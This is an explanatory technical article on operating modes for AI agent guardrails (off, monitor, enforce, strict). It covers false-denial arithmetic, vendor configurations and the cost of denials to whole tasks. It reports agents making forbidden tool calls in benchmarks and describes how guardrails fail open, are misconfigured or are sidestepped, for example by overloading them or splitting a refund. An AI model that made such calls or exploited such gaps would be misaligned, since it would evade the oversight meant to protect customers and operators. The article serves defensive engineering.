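# Operating modes for AI guardrails: choosing between off, monitor, enforce and strict

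## What a guardrail mode is and what it changes

A guardrail checks what an AI system reads, writes or does against a policy, independently of the AI model's own judgment. Its operating mode determines whether the check runs and what happens when something fails it. When the guardrail is off, the check doesn't run. In monitor mode, the software logs the failure and lets the action go ahead. In enforce mode, it stops or alters the action. Strict mode also enforces the policy, but with less tolerance for doubt. Monitor mode has many other names across products, including audit, detect, log-only and shadow.

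### Agents, tool calls and policies

The choice of mode matters most for agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool call is one action that other software carries out for the model, such as looking up an order, running a command or issuing a refund. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model either answers in text or calls a tool at each step, and the tool's output is added to the text the model reads before its next step. The model picks the tool and fills in the arguments without asking anyone. An agent that misreads something can therefore send a customer's money to the wrong account, while a chatbot making the same mistake would give its user a wrong answer.

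A policy is the set of rules or categories that defines what the guardrail should allow and deny. Putting the policy in the agent's own instructions helps a good deal. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes built to provoke a violation. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out forbidden calls in over 98% of episodes. With the policy, the figure fell to 14.8% in the kinds of task the benchmark's designers had developed for and 13.2% in new ones. The remaining violations, in roughly one episode in seven, are a reason to add a check that does not depend on the agent's compliance.

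Many of the calls such a check has to catch are mundane errors that can happen without an attacker. *LEANGUARD* (2026) counts the calls its guardrail stopped in a customer service simulation. The largest group, 572 calls, were actions the agent had no authority to take, mostly changes the customer had not confirmed or actions on something the customer did not own. Another 411 calls mostly came too early, for instance before the agent had established who the customer was.

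Guardrails test for violations in two ways. A fixed rule compares known quantities and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A typical one, from AWS's *Policy Overview*, lets a certain user process refunds only if the amount is under $500. A detector is a trained model that returns a score, such as 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a violation. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists both kinds, including exact-match word lists and probabilistic detectors of violent content or personal data.

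Hong and colleagues found that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements in three agent benchmarks, and that 95% of those needed only simple, low-overhead checks. Detectors are for questions that comparing fields can't settle, such as whether a web page contains text meant to hijack the agent. They also cause most of the difficulty with modes, because their errors depend on a threshold.

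### The verdict and its effect

The verdict is whether an action breaks the policy, and the effect is what happens to the action afterwards. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two stages. A policy engine first computes a decision on the request, and then the gateway in front of the tools either acts on that decision or only records it, depending on the mode. The same rule can reach the same verdicts on the same traffic in both modes.

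The table follows two refund requests through the four modes. In the first, an agent asks the payment software to refund $2,000, under a policy that forbids refunds above $500. The second is for $450, which is within the limit, but a fraud detector gives it a score of 0.6. In this example, strict mode lowers the threshold for that score from 0.7 to 0.5.

| Mode | $2,000 refund | $450 refund, detector score 0.6 |
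| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | The money goes out, and no verdict exists | The money goes out, and no score exists |
| Monitor (threshold 0.7) | The money goes out, and the log shows a violation | The money goes out, and the log shows the score |
| Enforce (threshold 0.7) | No refund; the agent receives a denial | The money goes out |
| Strict (threshold 0.5) | No refund; the agent receives a denial | No refund; the agent receives a denial |

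The monitor row can surprise people at first, because a guardrail in this mode does not block actions that break the policy. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a walkthrough on a developer blog, includes a test refund of $2,000 that the policy did not allow. The tool still returned a message that the refund had been processed successfully. This is correct behaviour for monitor mode, and a good reason not to count a guardrail in that mode as protection.

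Strict mode can mean several things. It can lower the threshold, which changes the verdict as well as the effect, since a score of 0.6 now counts as a violation. This doesn't affect the $2,000 refund, because a fixed rule has no threshold to lower. Strict mode can also deny whatever the guardrail cannot assess. *LEANGUARD* denies calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands. These made up 13% of the calls it stopped on a second benchmark, which includes attacks. Other strict settings deny when the guardrail breaks, or remove the user's option to override.

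Enforcement can be milder than a flat refusal. A guardrail for text may mask a social security number and let the rest through. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guardrail that intercepts each proposed tool call and passes it, blocks it or returns corrective feedback so the agent can try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call for good and alerts a person.

### False denials and misses

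A guardrail can go wrong in two directions. A false denial is a harmless action that it denies, or would deny if it were enforcing. A miss is a harmful action that it lets through. The false denial rate is the share of harmless actions that it denies, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it allows. (The technical literature says false positives and false negatives.)

An invented customer-service agent makes the numbers concrete. It handles 1,000 tasks a day with 10 tool calls each, so 10,000 calls, of which 20 are harmful: a refund to the wrong person, say, or an address change that the customer never requested. Its guardrail has a false denial rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. In enforce mode a day then looks like this:

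| | Denied | Allowed | All calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | about 118 | about 9,882 | 10,000 |

In one day, the guardrail stops 18 of the 20 harmful calls. It issues about 118 denials in total, so only about 15% of them are correct. In monitor mode the verdicts would be the same, but the guardrail would only log the 118 denials, and all 20 harmful calls would go through.

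Fixed rules also produce false denials. If a shop charges a customer $600 by mistake, it owes the customer $600, but the $500 rule denies the refund. The verdict is correct because the call breaks the policy, but the denial is false because the call does no harm. Someone has to change the rule to prevent this, since a better detector would give the same verdict.

### Why most denials are wrong when harm is rare

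People tend to hear "1% false denials" and conclude that 99% of denials are right. The 1% is a share of harmless calls, though, and harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1 in the example. One percent of a very large group comes to more than 90% of a very small one. Write p for the share of calls that are harmful (the base rate), m for the miss rate and f for the false denial rate. The share of denials that are right, which statisticians call precision, is then

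p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

With p = 0.002, m = 0.1 and f = 0.01, that is 0.0018 divided by 0.01178, or 15%.

By the same formula, cutting the false denial rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 64%, whereas catching every harmful call would raise it only to 17%. For half of all denials to be correct, the false denial rate would have to be about 0.18%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still has 58% real alarms. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate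 is the limiting factor. He also noted that when harm is rare, nearly all the records that raise no alarm are harmless. In the running example, only 2 of about 9,882 allowed calls are harmful.

Most alerts from detectors built for agents can also be false when attacks are rare, and the usual tests hide this because so many of their samples are attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then recalculated the results of their own detectors for sessions with a 2% attack rate. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which measures how well it ranks attacks above harmless cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but at its chosen threshold it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. A much stronger monitor, running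 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrongly flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions on another benchmark, yet only about a third of its alerts would be right at a 2% attack rate.

The same detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are right, falls as its target becomes rarer in the traffic. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override an AI system's instructions. For the best detector they trained, 89% of alerts were right when one input in ten was an injection, and 7% when it was one in a thousand. *StepShield* (2026) reports a precision of about 60% for an AI model that judges whether agents have gone rogue, in a test set where 8.1% had. With the same error rates and the 0.2% base rate of the running example, about 3% of that model's alerts would be right. So a vendor's precision figure is of little use without the base rate in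 the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors by how many injections they catch at a false positive rate of 1%, because a deployment that screens every tool output screens mostly harmless ones.

An operator can't assume that precision measured at one site will hold at the next. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) checked one event detector against an independent official record. On three pools of candidates, 81.7%, 9.0% and 0.0% of its detections were false. Someone who had measured precision only on the last two pools would have predicted 95.5% for the first, where it was 18.3%.

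The false denial rate also varies with the mix of harmless actions. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged just over 1% of harmless inputs in ordinary test data, but 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that touched on security or instructions. In the running example, 100 false denials a day could be spread thinly across all customers, or they could mean that one legitimate kind of request fails nearly every time, which is a worse problem but easier to find.

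Enforcement can still be the right choice. A guardrail that is wrong in 85% of its denials still stops 18 harmful calls a day. Whether that justifies the false denials depends on how much each one disrupts the agent's work, and an agent that can retry loses little.

### What a mode trades off

Setting a mode means balancing the harm the guardrail lets through, the harmless work it stops, and the risk of changing the mode.

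Changing the threshold improves one of the first two at the expense of the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a cautious and a less cautious setting of one guardrail, a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The cautious setting is the first stage alone, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. The less cautious setting, which Anthropic deployed, adds a second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. At those rates, the cautious setting in the running example would stop about two more harmful calls a day but wrongly block about 800 more harmless ones. The estimate of two is uncertain because the miss rates come from only 52 real harmful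 actions. The estimate of 800 is much more reliable because it is based on 10,000 real tool calls.

The risk of changing modes is easier to overlook because neither error rate measures it. When a guardrail switches from monitor to enforce, every flaw in the policy that was previously only logged can immediately interrupt people's work, across all traffic. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites decades of evidence that configuration changes are the dominant cause of outages in computing generally, and a change of mode is a configuration change. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a near miss after developers attached a checker to a working agent system in monitor mode. On the first run, a rule against fabricated, repetitive text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat. In enforce mode, the same false positive would have recurred every day. The developers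 fixed the problem the same day, before it could do any damage, and the next 26 days of monitoring produced no further alarms.

Monitoring provided that safety while letting little harm through, but in other cases it can let through more. In the running example, enforcement would stop 18 harmful calls a day, so 26 days of monitoring would let through 468 harmful calls that the guardrail had identified.

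## Specifying what each mode does

The name "enforce" doesn't fully define what a mode does. A specification also has to state what the guardrail inspects, such as tool calls or only chat messages, and what effect a violation has, including what the agent receives after a denial. It has to cover what happens when the check itself fails, for example what happens to a refund if the guardrail crashes while checking it. It also has to state who may override the guardrail and at what level someone sets the mode.

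### What the guardrail inspects

Software can check an agent's work at several points. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for describing such checks, lists eight: when the agent starts, when it receives user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, when it returns its final answer, and when it shuts down. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes a commercial gateway with only the four around model and tool calls.

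For an agent that can do damage, the check before the tool call matters most, because a call that fails the check never runs. A check on the tool's result comes too late to stop a refund, but it can still keep a leaked password or an attacker's instructions from reaching the model.

A guardrail's mode has no effect on content the guardrail doesn't check, and it's easy to leave such gaps. In Microsoft's Foundry platform, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. If the agent's guardrail checks for violent content only in user input and final output, nothing checks tool calls or tool results for it. TrueFoundry skips its output checks when the model streams its answer piece by piece, since those checks need the whole text. Google's Model Armor, a filter for prompts and responses, doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs when it runs inside Google's agent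 platform, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

The specification should also define how much context the check receives. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* describes a detector that reads each tool call together with the conversation so far. It flags a call only if the call is dangerous and nothing in the user's or developer's messages justifies it. Text returned by a tool never counts as justification, because an attacker may have written it. The detector can therefore flag an email in one conversation and allow the same email in another. Lakera also offers a list of allowed or denied tools, which gives the same result regardless of the conversation.

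### What effect a violation has

The mildest thing a guardrail can do is write a log entry. It can also warn, mask part of the text, ask a person, deny the action or end the session. Microsoft's specification covers most of these effects with four verdicts (allow, warn, deny and escalate) plus redaction.

Products don't offer every effect for every kind of violation. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, masking is available only for sensitive information, such as names and email addresses, so violent text can only be allowed or blocked. Model Armor can mask a prompt, but its integration with the agent platform does not pass on the masked version. In blocking mode, it rejects the whole prompt instead, even if the team asked for masking.

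Guardrails for agents also differ in who learns about a violation. In a small open-source agent documented in idelchi's *Guardrail*, a blocked tool call returns an error to the model, which then continues with its next call. In log mode, the user sees an on-screen notice that the model never sees. Lakera's detector can return a reason for the user and a separate instruction that developers can pass to the agent to steer it away from the action.

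Some guardrails only report what they find and leave other software to act on it. Lakera's product, now branded as Check Point, returns a field called "flagged" to the application that requested the check. According to Lakera's *Policies*, the field is true in Enforce mode whenever a detector finds a threat, but always false in Detect mode. An optional breakdown still shows what the detectors found. An operator can therefore change modes without touching the application's code, but Enforce mode stops nothing unless the application has been written to act on the flag.

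The specification should also cover timing. TrueFoundry runs some input checks while the model works and cancels the model request if a check fails, which is safe enough because nobody has used the answer yet. Its checks on tool calls finish before the tool runs. Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, which covers agent applications, offers supervisor agents in blocking and non-blocking versions. In the non-blocking version, the main agent continues while the supervisor is still assessing it. That could be acceptable when the supervisor is looking for a mismatch between speech and text, but a check on a refund needs to finish before the refund is issued.

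### What happens when the check fails

A guardrail is often a call to another company's server, which can crash or respond too slowly. A system that then allows the action fails open, and one that denies it fails closed. TrueFoundry makes this part of the mode:

| Setting | Call breaks the policy | Guardrail crashes or times out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | Allow and log | Allow |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Deny | Allow |
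| Enforce | Deny | Deny |

When harm is rare, failing closed blocks many harmless calls for each harmful one it stops. In the running example, an hour's outage affects about 417 calls, of which on average less than one is harmful. Failing closed denies them all, or about 500 harmless calls for each harmful one. A working guardrail denies only five or six. But the outage average assumes harmful calls arrive at random. An attacker who can overload the guardrail, or who waits for it to break, can send all of them during the outage. This is a reason to treat a refund and an order lookup differently, even if the same guardrail checks both.

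The length of the timeout also affects the result. MuleSoft's connector for Bedrock Guardrails waits five seconds by default and then rejects the request, unless an administrator has switched on "Fail Open". The idelchi agent waits up to two minutes. If a system fails closed, a short timeout makes it deny any request whose check is slow, while a long timeout keeps the customer waiting.

A guardrail in enforce mode can still fail open. Even in the INSPECT_AND_BLOCK mode of Model Armor's integration, the platform skips the check and processes the request if the service is unreachable or has an internal error. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts and responses.

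A guardrail in monitor mode can also fail closed. The Lakera guardrail plugin for Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, has a log-only setting called "alert" that lets flagged requests through, but a separate option controls what happens on errors and timeouts. The idelchi agent can similarly combine log mode with denial on error. If either tool were set to log only and fail closed, it would let through every request flagged as harmful but block any request it couldn't check.

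A guardrail can also return an answer that makes no sense. The idelchi guardrail asks a second model to reply "safe" or "unsafe" and treats any other reply as unsafe. Such a reply counts as a violation, not an error, so block mode denies the call even when the operator has chosen to fail open.

### Who may override, and at what level

Several products let the calling application choose a guardrail for a single request. In Microsoft's Foundry, a request header can replace the guardrail that the administrator assigned to the model. TrueFoundry's equivalent can only add checks to the administrator's policies. Anyone who can edit the application's code can therefore switch to a weaker guardrail in Foundry, if one exists, but can't weaken protection this way in TrueFoundry.

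The same question arises between levels of an organization. Google lets administrators set minimum requirements, called floor settings, for an organization, a folder or a project. Despite the name, the settings at the lowest level take precedence, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, and a project can disable the settings it inherits. Google does not allow new filter templates that are less strict than the floor in force. Laxer templates created before that floor can still exist, and Google reports them to customers on its higher service tiers. Microsoft has policies that require minimum guardrails across a whole subscription, and most users lack permission to create these policies.

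The narrowest level available may still be too broad. TrueFoundry's *Guardrails for Agents* attaches guardrails to a tool or model and to the users calling it, and lists rules for an individual agent as a future feature. Until then, two agents that use the same payment tool on behalf of the same user get the same mode, however different their jobs are. (Whether a person may approve an individual action after a denial is a separate matter, which depends on how people handle such requests.)

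### AgentCore Policy in detail

Amazon answers most of these questions exactly for AgentCore Policy, which checks the tool calls that agents send through a gateway. The product became generally available in March 2026, and since June its rules have been able to use detectors as well as fixed conditions, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026).

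Administrators write the rules in a language called Cedar. Each rule, which AWS calls a policy, either permits or forbids, and it can have conditions on the caller, the tool and the tool's arguments. A policy engine holds a set of these and decides on each request. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure:

1. If any forbid policy matches the request, deny it.
2. If no forbid policy matches and at least one permit policy does, allow it.
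3. If no policy matches, deny it.

The first step is called forbid-wins, and the last is default-deny. An agent can therefore do only what some policy permits and none forbids.

Two settings then determine what the decision does, and confusingly both have a value called LOG_ONLY. One applies to the engine as a whole, the other to each policy. They combine as follows in AWS's documentation:

| | Policy is ACTIVE | Policy is LOG_ONLY |
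| --- | --- | --- |
| Engine is in ENFORCE | The policy contributes to the decision, and the gateway acts on it | AgentCore logs the policy's result, and the active policies decide |
| Engine is in LOG_ONLY | AgentCore logs the decision, and the gateway denies nothing | AgentCore logs the result, and the gateway denies nothing |

The engine's setting takes precedence, so when the engine only logs, no policy can stop a call.

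An enforcing engine computes each live decision from the active policies alone, so a monitored policy can't alter it. The engine evaluates monitored policies against the same request but sends their results only to logs and metrics. This applies to permits as well as forbids, so a monitored permit doesn't grant access.

Suppose the customer-service agent's gateway has one policy permitting refunds under $500 and a new one forbidding refunds with a fraud score above 0.5. The agent requests a refund of $450 with a score of 0.6.

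| Engine | Permit policy | Forbid policy | What happens to the refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENFORCE | ACTIVE | ACTIVE | The gateway denies it, because forbid wins |
| ENFORCE | ACTIVE | LOG_ONLY | It goes out, and the log shows that the forbid policy would have changed the decision |
| ENFORCE | LOG_ONLY | LOG_ONLY | The gateway denies it, because no active policy permits it |
| LOG_ONLY | ACTIVE | ACTIVE | It goes out, and the log shows a denial |

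Setting both policies to LOG_ONLY blocks every refund, because a permit policy that only logs grants no permission and default-deny applies. To observe all the policies without blocking anything, the operator has to put the engine itself in LOG_ONLY.

When the forbid policy alone is in LOG_ONLY, the $450 refund is a decision flip, meaning its outcome would have changed if the policy had been active. A $2,000 refund with the same fraud score would match the forbid policy without causing a flip, because no policy permits a refund that large. AWS's procedure for deciding when to promote a policy relies on the number of flips. It tests each monitored policy with the active ones but without the other monitored ones, so a refund that two monitored policies would each have denied counts as a flip for both.

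An administrator changes a policy's mode by updating the policy, and the engine's mode by updating the gateway. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* lists separate permissions for these two updates. Someone who can update gateways but not policies could take every policy on a gateway out of enforcement with one change, so the permission to update gateways needs at least as much protection as the permission to update policies.

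### How five products compare

Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's content filter, has a detect setting that reports violations but lets the content through. Microsoft's equivalent, "Annotate only", labels the response without blocking it. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, anyone can use this setting for some filters, including the one for attempts to override the model's instructions. Using it for the violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm filters requires approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft is not accepting new managed customers.

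| Product | Monitor | Enforce | Restriction or side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Detect | Block or mask | Masks only sensitive information |
| Google Model Armor with Gemini | Inspect only | Inspect and block | Content passes unscreened during an outage |
| Microsoft Foundry | Annotate only | Annotate and block | Monitor setting not available for agents |
| Lakera | Detect | Enforce | The application has to act on the flag |
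| TrueFoundry | Audit | Enforce, or Enforce But Ignore On Error | Only plain Enforce denies during an outage |

Teams using Microsoft Foundry's guardrails for agents can't follow the usual sequence of monitoring first and enforcing later, because these guardrails, which are still in preview, always block when they detect a risk. A team could run the annotate setting on the underlying model instead, but it wouldn't learn what the checks on tool calls and tool results would flag, because those checks exist only for agents.

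Defaults also differ. Model Armor's integration starts in inspect-only mode when an administrator enables it from the command line. A new AgentCore policy starts as ACTIVE unless its author specifies otherwise. AWS's developer guide calls ENFORCE the default for the engine, but its technical reference, *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, lists the engine's mode as a required field. Accepting the defaults could leave one product only logging and another blocking customers immediately, so it's safer to specify the mode every time.

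### What "strict" can mean

Besides a lower threshold, strict mode can mean denial when the guardrail has no clear answer, or no override.

Google's safety levels for agent applications, called relaxed, balanced and strict, are closest to a change of threshold because they change what counts as a violation. At the relaxed level, the guardrail always blocks explicitly harmful content and otherwise favours flexibility and speed. At the strict level, it never allows generated content with sensitive elements. A separate setting determines whether a violation leads to a fixed reply, a handoff to another agent or a newly generated response. Lakera also separates the threshold from the response, with four sensitivity levels from "lenient" to "paranoid" that an operator sets independently of Detect or Enforce.

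Denying a request when the guardrail has no clear answer covers both default-deny (no rule allows the request) and failing closed (the guardrail itself fails). A system can do one without the other. For example, an engine may deny every unlisted tool, while the gateway in front of it lets everything through when the engine is down.

The three changes are independent, as the refund example shows. The starting point is an enforcing guardrail that has a threshold of 0.7, fails open and lets a supervisor override a denial. Each row changes one of those settings.

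| Change | $450 refund, score 0.6 | $450 refund, detector down | $2,000 refund, supervisor overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Goes out | Goes out | Goes out |
| Threshold lowered to 0.5 | Denied | Goes out | Goes out |
| Fails closed | Goes out | Denied | Goes out |
| No override | Goes out | Goes out | Denied |

Each kind of strictness blocks different refunds and causes a different problem. One produces more false denials every day, another halts refunds during outages, and a third leaves some customers with no employee who can help them. A lower threshold does nothing to stop staff from approving bad refunds. A specification should therefore name the setting to be tightened and avoid the word "strict".

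### Faults that a bad specification causes

The most dangerous fault is a guardrail that appears to enforce but doesn't, and the clearest case is an ACTIVE policy in a LOG_ONLY engine. A list of the policies won't reveal the fault, because the engine's mode is part of the gateway's configuration. In AWS's sample list, even a monitored policy has the status "ACTIVE", with its mode in a different column. The mistake could stay hidden until an emergency. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a short emergency policy that forbids every tool call on the gateway, but it stops none of them if the engine is in LOG_ONLY.

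A monitor that isn't working can produce a log with no violations, so such a log is reassuring only if it also shows that the checks ran. If AgentCore's gateway lacks permission to read its policy engine's configuration, LOG_ONLY mode fails without a proper error message. The problem surfaces only when someone switches to enforcement and the gateway denies all tool calls, including those that policies permit. This mistake is easy to make because the command-line tool that creates the gateway doesn't add the permissions it needs.

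A setting's label can mislead administrators about how strict it is. Microsoft's content filters have thresholds of low, medium and high severity. A filter set to low blocks mild content and everything worse, so low is the strictest setting, as *Configure content filters* states. Microsoft's newer overview of guardrails describes the same behaviour but wrongly labels low "least restrictive" and high "most restrictive". An administrator who trusts those labels and picks high for safety will block only the most severe content. In Bedrock Guardrails, by contrast, a filter strength of high is the strictest, because it blocks content even when the detector has low confidence.

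Microsoft's thresholds for harmful content are based on how severe the content is, while those in Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* are based on the detector's confidence that the content is harmful. A mild insult can score low on severity and high on confidence, so "medium" in one product doesn't correspond to "medium" in the other.

Small errors in a rule can persist whichever mode is chosen. AWS's introduction to Cedar describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its example policy allows only amounts below 500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, AWS analyses the whole set and rejects it if it contains conflicts or redundant rules. This catches contradictions between policies, but the refund policy is consistent with itself and differs only from what its author wanted.

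A missing setting can make a guardrail stricter than intended. If a request to Lakera has no project identifier, the service applies a default policy that runs all its managed detectors at the most sensitive level. Forgetting the identifier could therefore cause many false denials, which changing the project's own policy would not fix.

Most of these faults show up in a short test of the deployed system. Lakera suggests attempting one tool call that the guardrail should deny and one that it should permit. For the refund agent, the tester should use a test payment account and check whether money moved, because the log can record a denial even when the refund goes out. A refund of exactly $500 would expose the error in AWS's example. Repeating the test with the guardrail disconnected shows whether the system fails open or closed.

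## Estimating what false denials cost an agent's task

A false denial rate is measured per call, but a customer cares only about the outcome of the whole task, such as whether a refund arrives. An agent that makes many calls for one task risks a false denial on each, so even a low rate per call can mean that a large share of tasks have at least one. Whether the task then fails depends on how well the agent handles the denial.

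### From calls to tasks

As before, f is the false denial rate. Let n be the number of calls in a task. If every call carries the same risk, independently of the others, the chance that a task meets at least one false denial is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Many false denials do no lasting damage, because the agent finds another way to finish. Let r be the share of false denials from which it recovers. A call then ruins the task with probability f(1 − r), and the chance that at least one call does so is

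1 − (1 − f(1 − r))^n

With a false denial rate of 1% and recovery from 80% of false denials, the formulas give:

| Calls per task | Tasks with at least one false denial | Tasks ruined by one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 87% | 33% |

The first row shows the customer-service agent, which handles 1,000 tasks a day. About 96 of those tasks run into a false denial and about 20 fail because of one, while the guardrail stops 18 harmful calls. A coding agent that makes 200 calls per task would fail a third of its tasks with the same guardrail. Even at a false-denial rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic measured for Claude Code's deployed classifier, a 200-call task has a 55% chance of at least one false denial.

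For small risks, the second formula is close to n × f × (1 − r). Raising the recovery rate r from 80% to 90% therefore saves as many tasks as halving the detector's false denial rate f. To keep losses on 200-call tasks to 2%, a team would have to cut f from 1% to 0.05% or raise r to 99%.

### Why false denials are not independent

Both formulas assume that false denials occur independently from call to call, but they rarely do. The $500 refund rule denies every legitimate refund of $600, even if the agent repeats the call, but it never denies an order lookup. Its false denials are therefore concentrated in a few tasks, and the rest have none.

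The average false denial rate gives only a range for the share of tasks affected. At a 1% rate and 10 calls per task, the share lies between 1%, if one task in a hundred has all its calls denied, and 10%, if no task has more than one false denial. If false denials are independent, the share is 9.6%. At 200 calls per task, the range is 1% to 100%, so the independence formula is little more than a starting point.

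Clustering also changes r, because an agent blocked by a badly written rule will probably meet the same rule on its next attempt. If the false denials in the running example clustered completely, the agent would recover from none of them, but they would ruin 10 tasks a day instead of 20. The formulas also leave out the extra calls that a recovery takes, each of which must pass the guardrail too.

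*AgentPolicyForge* reports results from longer runs. A guardrail trained for the study judged the calls in 114 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, with about 15 calls per run. It blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 harmless runs. If false denials were independent from call to call, a rate of about 7% per call would produce that result. In the study's main tests, the same guardrail blocked something in only 6% to 7% of harmless episodes. The length of the runs explains part of the increase, but the recorded runs also came from a different source, and 18 runs is a very small sample.

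### What to count

Failed tasks are the most visible cost of false denials. An estimate should count:

- retries, because the agent has to propose something else and the guardrail has to check it
- tokens, the pieces of text that model providers charge for, because the agent rereads the conversation on every attempt
- delay, for the customer and for any work that waits on the task
- staff time, when an employee takes over the task or reviews the denial
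- abandoned tasks, including those where the customer leaves without complaining
- workarounds, when someone gets the same result by a route that the guardrail doesn't check

Workarounds are the hardest to see. An employee who splits a $600 refund into two of $300 gets past the $500 rule, and the log shows two permitted refunds.

A guardrail takes time and perhaps tokens on every call it checks, even in monitor mode. Switching from monitor mode to enforcement adds only the losses that follow a denial, so it helps to estimate those separately from the overhead of checking.

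*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a guardrail that applies written logical rules to each tool call. In customer-service tests, its median decision took less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, one of its policies raised the median runtime by about 6% but the mean by 30%, from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds. A typical run hardly slowed down, while some runs slowed down a great deal. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of the overhead to the extra exchanges with the model that follow a denial.

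### The Verifier Tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how a checking step affects whole tasks. They used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state.

The agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the plain design, tool calls took effect immediately. The second design added a planner before the agent and a verifier after it, with the same model playing all three roles. The third was identical except that the verifier's instructions also stated the domain's rules. When the verifier rejected a proposal, the agent received the reason and could revise the proposal, with at most three attempts per turn. Running each combination of model and design three times on 165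 tasks produced 2,970 episodes.

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. But in most settings the agents achieved what the paper calls safe success, completing a task correctly and within the rules, on fewer than 5% of tasks. Recovery after a rejection ranged from nearly zero to 21%, and the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. They call this extra effort the verifier tax.

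Someone who reads only those figures could conclude that enforcement ruined the tasks. The results for each setting point elsewhere:

| Model and domain | Success, plain agent | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, plain agent | Safe success, verifier with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
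| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Overall success barely changed. The largest change, a drop of 3.4 points for GLM-4-9B in the airline domain, was within the study's margin of error. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and with one it either stayed the same or rose.

The recovery figures need even more care. Sah and colleagues define recovery as the success rate on tasks with at least one intervention. A model that completes about 23% of its tasks anyway cannot score much above that, so a 21% recovery rate is close to normal performance. The near-zero figure covers only what the paper calls safety rejections, and GPT-OSS-20B had three of those in retail. In the category that yields the 21% figure, the same model completed 17% of its retail tasks.

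The paper later gives a more useful comparison. Episodes with no rejection and no software error succeeded 21.3% of the time, while those with a rejection but no error succeeded 18.7% of the time. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that about 88% of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded still did after a rejection. This is at best a rough stand-in for r, because the rejected episodes may have been harder to begin with and many of the rejections were correct.

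The same comparison suggests that disruptions compound. Errors alone lowered success to 13.1%. If rejections and errors reduced success independently, episodes with both would succeed about 11.5% of the time, but they succeeded 7.7% of the time. Harder tasks may lead to more rejections and more errors, which would produce the same pattern.

Most of the increase in tokens comes from running a planner and a verifier at every turn. The verifier used about as many tokens without the domain's rules as with them. A team that ran this design in monitor mode would already be using most of the extra tokens. A guardrail made of fixed rules would need no extra model calls.

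### Limits of the experiment

The agents were weak, and every combination completed less than 30% of its tasks. A model that struggles with ordinary work has little chance of planning around a refusal. Sah and colleagues note that much larger models may recover differently.

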